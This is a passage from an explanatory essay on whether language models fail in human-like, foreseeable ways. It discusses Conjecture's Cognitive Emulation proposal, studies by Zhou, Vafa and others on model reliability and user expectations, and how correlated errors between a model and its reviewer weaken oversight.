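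The researchers then told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as human participants and described the original experiment, including that the participants were university students. The prompt changed little, and Gemini switched between potions even more than people did. To imitate a limited memory, the researchers also shortened the text the models could look back on, but this didn't produce the human strategy either.

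Centaur also took part and did worse than people during practice. Its potion choices differed from theirs in most respects, even though it had been trained for this kind of experiment. Researchers therefore can't treat a model's lower accuracy as evidence that it simulates people successfully.

People saw the game on a screen while most models read it as text, which limits the comparison. To check whether this difference affected the results, Molinaro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play on the same kind of screen, and their conclusions held.

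Simulated patients, which doctors can use to practise difficult conversations, mainly need a realistic manner. Here too, the stronger assistant isn't always the better simulator. In the conversations that Hasan and colleagues generated for training, GPT-4.1's patients scored lower for human likeness (−5.4) than those of GPT-4.1 mini (−4.6) and the still smaller GPT-4.1 nano (−4.0). The GPT-5 family showed no such trend. Hasan and colleagues' trained 14-billion-parameter model also seemed more human than GPT-4o-mini, though it had an advantage even before the training. A model trained to simulate patients can sound more like one than a general assistant does, but it won't necessarily misunderstand a diagnosis as a patient might.

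### What a model can do and what it does by default

Molinaro and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The evidence for a tradeoff in capabilities is weak. Centaur's training added 0.15% more weights to Llama and left the original weights unchanged, so an operator can recover the original model by removing the added ones. Ishikawa and colleagues also relied on this separation during training. They switched the added weights on to write answers about fear and desire, and off so that the original model could score those answers.

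The conflict between human-like and correct answers is harder to avoid in a model's default behaviour. If 60% of people get a question wrong, a model can't reproduce that mix of answers and also answer correctly every time it gets the same request. Users need a way to choose between the two, such as a prompt, a separate model or an added component that the operator can switch on.

The signal then becomes a source of error itself. Suppose that an assistant is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions of this kind, and that its simulation of people is wrong on 60%. If it mistakes 2% of ordinary requests for requests to simulate someone, its overall error rate is

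0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.2%

That is more than double the original rate, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A switch that the operator controls avoids most of this risk. A prompt is more convenient, but the model then has to infer from the wording whether a user wants the correct answer or the one people would give.

Current models can adopt a human manner when asked, and large ones can forecast how a population will answer. They are much less able to learn, forget and explore as a particular person would, even when asked to. This limitation is the main obstacle to having both a reliable mode and a human-like mode in one model.

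## Whether human-like errors make failures easier to foresee

People who work together learn to allow for each other's mistakes. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment, and an editor checks the figures in a tired colleague's article. If models failed in the same ways as people, the same precautions would work for them. Human-like errors might then make a model more reliable in practice, even if somewhat less accurate, because users could predict which answers to distrust.

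A less accurate model can leave a user with fewer mistakes if its mistakes are predictable. In an invented example, Model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its ten mistakes are scattered at random. Model B answers only 80 correctly, but all its mistakes are on the 20 questions that involve very long sums, which people also find hard. The user can send 20 questions to an expert. Sending the long sums corrects all of Model B's mistakes. With Model A, the user has to choose 20 questions at random, which catches two mistakes on average and leaves eight.

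Relying on an expert where a model is likely to fail works only if the user can tell which questions the model will get wrong and the expert doesn't make the same mistakes. In tests of models from 2020 to 2023, people's expectations didn't reliably predict where the models would fail. A reviewer who makes the same errors as a model is also less likely to notice them.

### The Cognitive Emulation proposal

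Conjecture, an AI safety company based in London, set out to design AI systems whose failures people could foresee. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that would play chess well for the same reasons that people do. They would reproduce the logical steps of human thought but not the workings of neurons. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gave the same result as human reasoning and did nothing unexpected in the background.

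The proposal used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it. This was meant to keep a system's abilities within a human range, for which laws and workplaces already have safeguards. A test of this was whether the systems could replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. In unfamiliar situations, the systems would "default to human-like failure modes" instead of failing unpredictably.

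Conjecture claimed only that we know much more about the conditions in which people behave acceptably, not that people are inherently safe. It also expected that developers could leave out most human emotions and desires. The proposal didn't require a system to copy anchoring or base-rate neglect.

A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described a more practical benefit. The system would show its steps in readable language, so a user who got a wrong answer could find and change the faulty step. Developers would build it from small models trained for specific tasks, with a person supervising.

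Conjecture openly accepted a loss of capability. The original proposal called the approach "a slower path" to artificial general intelligence and compared it with the chess program Deep Blue, which required a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero. The introduction said the systems would, by design, be less powerful than superintelligence.

### Objections to the proposal

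Readers who commented on *Cognitive Emulation* asked how anyone would build such a system. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI. In the post *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, two anonymous writers called the project incredibly ambitious and doubted it was feasible, but acknowledged that the missing details made it hard to judge. They also warned readers not to assume they were unbiased.

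One commenter thought the systems would be harder to build than any other form of general AI, because they resembled approaches that had failed before deep learning. If so, competitors would probably build more powerful systems first, and safer designs would do little to reduce the risks from those systems.

Other commenters questioned whether human-like systems would be safe. One pointed out that company leaders already race each other to develop dangerous technology. Another listed human weaknesses, such as being hard to understand and easy to manipulate, and argued that designers should aim for something better from the start. A third replied that developers can inspect, edit and reset an artificial system, which they can't do with a person. This is a good reason to expect more control, but that control would come from access to the system's workings, not its resemblance to people.

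The meaning of "a human range of abilities" is also unclear. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* argued that understanding the brain of a two-year-old would not reveal what that person could do at 30, so understanding a system's current abilities might not be enough to predict its future ones. A commenter asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, still has human-level abilities. Speed matters because precautions against human error are designed for a human pace. Suppose a clerk processes 50 forms a day and makes a mistake on one in 100, so a supervisor has to find one mistake every two days. A system with the same error rate that processes 50,000 forms a day makes 500 mistakes a day, and the supervisor can't keep up even if every mistake is a familiar one.

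Conjecture replied that it planned to answer the questions within a couple of weeks. A later comment asked whether the answers were still coming.

### How the programme changed

By February 2024, Conjecture was "all in" on the approach, according to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, in *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024). He now presented it as a way to make reliable AI for businesses. The company would break a task into simple building blocks, use language models and ordinary software to perform each one with perfect accuracy, and combine the blocks into larger tasks. The resulting system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple instructions in order every time.

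Such high accuracy matters because errors accumulate over a sequence of steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the sequence succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

This promise differed from the one in 2023. People get bored and lose their place, so a system that performs the same task any number of times without fault or distraction doesn't fail as they do. The system was now human-like in how it divided a task into steps, and its reliability came from making each step less human. Neither the original proposal nor Leahy's update included measurements of how often the systems failed or whether users could foresee the failures.

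*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) described the goal as "cognitive software", meaning programs for the kind of work that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper. Leahy and Alfour wanted engineers to understand and test such programs part by part, as good engineers do with other software. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence. The closure leaves the central claim about foreseeable failures without a public test, but it doesn't show that the idea was wrong, because companies close for many reasons.

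### Easy questions that models got wrong

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether ordinary language models fail where people expect. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five sets of questions and worded each question in 15 ways.

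| Questions | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | How often a digit must be carried |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the starting city is |
| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level questions | Human ratings |
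| Transformations | Reformat or edit information | Length of the text and amount of change |

The team surveyed people and converted each measure to a 0-to-100 scale of how often people expected an average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, for example, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

On average, models did worse on questions that people considered harder. This human-like pattern gives users some idea of when to expect errors. But models were rarely reliable even on the easiest questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five sets, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

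The models' failures also became harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues sorted responses into correct, wrong and "avoidant", meaning that the model gave no answer. Post-trained models gave more correct answers than base models and were less sensitive to wording, but they also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Models also did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, as they would have if they could detect which questions they were likely to get wrong.

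The title's "less reliable" depends on how one counts these responses. In the invented example below, each model receives 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of all failures | Correct, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 60% |
| Later model | 60 | 35 | 5 | 88% | 63% |

The later model does much worse on one of the study's measures, the share of failures that are wrong answers. Yet users have slightly more reason to trust an answer from it than one from the earlier model. They have lost the obvious warning that came with half of the earlier model's responses. Much of the base models' avoidance was text that didn't address the question, so these models were not necessarily declining because they could detect their own limits.

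In a second survey, people judged whether models' outputs were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. In the other question sets, Zhou and colleagues found very few levels of difficulty at which people could safely supervise the models. People could recognise hard questions but did not reject more answers to them, so a foreseeable failure can still do harm if the user accepts the answer anyway.

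### What people expect after seeing one answer

Users also form expectations from a model's earlier answers. Someone who sees a colleague solve a college physics problem reasonably assumes that the colleague can do simple arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied whether such inferences are accurate for language models.

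They compare two hypothetical models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems may trust it with all three subjects, while using the first only for arithmetic. If the user asks each model equally many questions on each subject they trust it with, the second gets two thirds of its questions right and the first gets all of them right.

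To measure real expectations, the team asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The team collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the team increasingly chose pairs that were likely to change them. They used the responses to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict people's expectations. BERT predicted that people would change their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a correct one.

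The team then compared the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For each question, the score is

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right. The number α controls how much false confidence counts. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure has an α of 99, so confidence in a wrong answer matters 99 times as much as doubt about a right one. The team divided the total by the highest possible score, which makes 1 a perfect match.

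| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score when mistakes mattered least and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the difference at the strictest level, an α of 99, is small. The score there depends almost entirely on how confident people are that the model will correctly answer questions it actually gets wrong, which works out at roughly 61% for Alpaca and 63% for GPT-4. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions instead of people's own estimates. It also assumed that people had seen only one answer, whereas a regular user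 sees hundreds and may learn a model's peculiarities.

In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but then failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed somebody or one who took away a child's games for skipping school. A person who knows Hume's moral philosophy can easily answer the second question. Models would be easier to predict if their abilities came in the same combinations as people's, and this wouldn't require them to share any human bias.

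### Signs from newer models

Both studies describe models that are now several generations old, and neither covered models that reason at length before answering. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported the same problems in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team selected the examples, so they show that these failures still occurred but not how often.

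More recent evidence is indirect. The models that Avena and colleagues tested in 2026 did worse on disguised versions of famous probability paradoxes than on the originals. Users who saw a model solve the original would probably expect it to solve the disguised version too, so success on one question could still mislead them.

A model could also make its failures foreseeable by stating how confident it is, even if its errors aren't human-like. But when Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on general-assistant tasks, newer agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than older agents' did.

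### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Suppose that two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 20%, and the second judge catches nothing. In general, if both have an error rate e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

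share of questions both get wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Model's errors that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

A less accurate model can be more useful to a reviewer if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. One model gets only 10% wrong, but the reviewer gets all of those wrong too. Another gets 25% wrong, independently of the reviewer. If someone correctly settles every disagreement between the reviewer and the model, errors remain on 10% of the questions with the first model and 5% with the second. However, the reviewer disagrees with the first model on 10% of the questions and with the second on 35%, so using the second model takes much more work.

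When a model and its reviewer fail on the same questions, the failures are less harmful if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each question has four options and both fail on the same 20% of questions. If each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on only 6.7% of all questions. On the other 13.3%, their disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong. The reviewer has to answer before seeing the model's answer, though, because it may influence theirs.

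People and models make some of the same errors. Lampinen and colleagues found that believable conclusions sway both, so a reviewer who relied on intuition would probably approve a model's invalid argument for a believable claim. On digit span tasks, however, people and models make different kinds of errors.

The survey of supervisors by Zhou and colleagues doesn't show how much this overlap matters in practice. Participants often accepted wrong answers, but they may have shared the model's misconception, been unable to check the answer, or trusted the model. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to have participants answer the questions before seeing the model's answers. Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem, because models often make the same errors, as they did on the questions about Colombian law.

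### Which errors suit which uses

Human-like errors are easiest to foresee when they come from difficulty that people can recognise. Anyone can see that a sum with 60-digit numbers is hard and use a calculator. Errors that come from a tempting intuition are harder to foresee because the question seems easy. Someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents won't think to check a model that gives the same answer. A psychologist designing a system could anticipate the error and send such questions to another program, but most users could not.

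Being able to foresee a model's failures helps most when people decide in advance which work to give it and don't check every answer. A company that uses a model to reply to routine letters needs to know which letters to keep for its staff. A model that reliably fails on long or unusual letters may serve the company better than a slightly more accurate one that occasionally mishandles a simple request. Foreseeable failures are also an advantage when a model takes over one person's job in a procedure with safeguards against human mistakes, provided the safeguards can keep up with the model's speed.

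A second opinion is more useful if its errors differ from those of the first. A doctor who asks a model to check a diagnosis, or an auditor who uses one to look for mistakes in accounts, gains little if the model misses the same things they do. For these uses, developers should measure how often the model is right when the person is wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

When answers are easy to check reliably, neither human-like errors nor stranger ones matter much. For example, a program can test whether an anagram uses the right letters and forms a real word, however strange the model's failed attempts were. Users can then choose the model that most often finds a correct answer within their time and budget.
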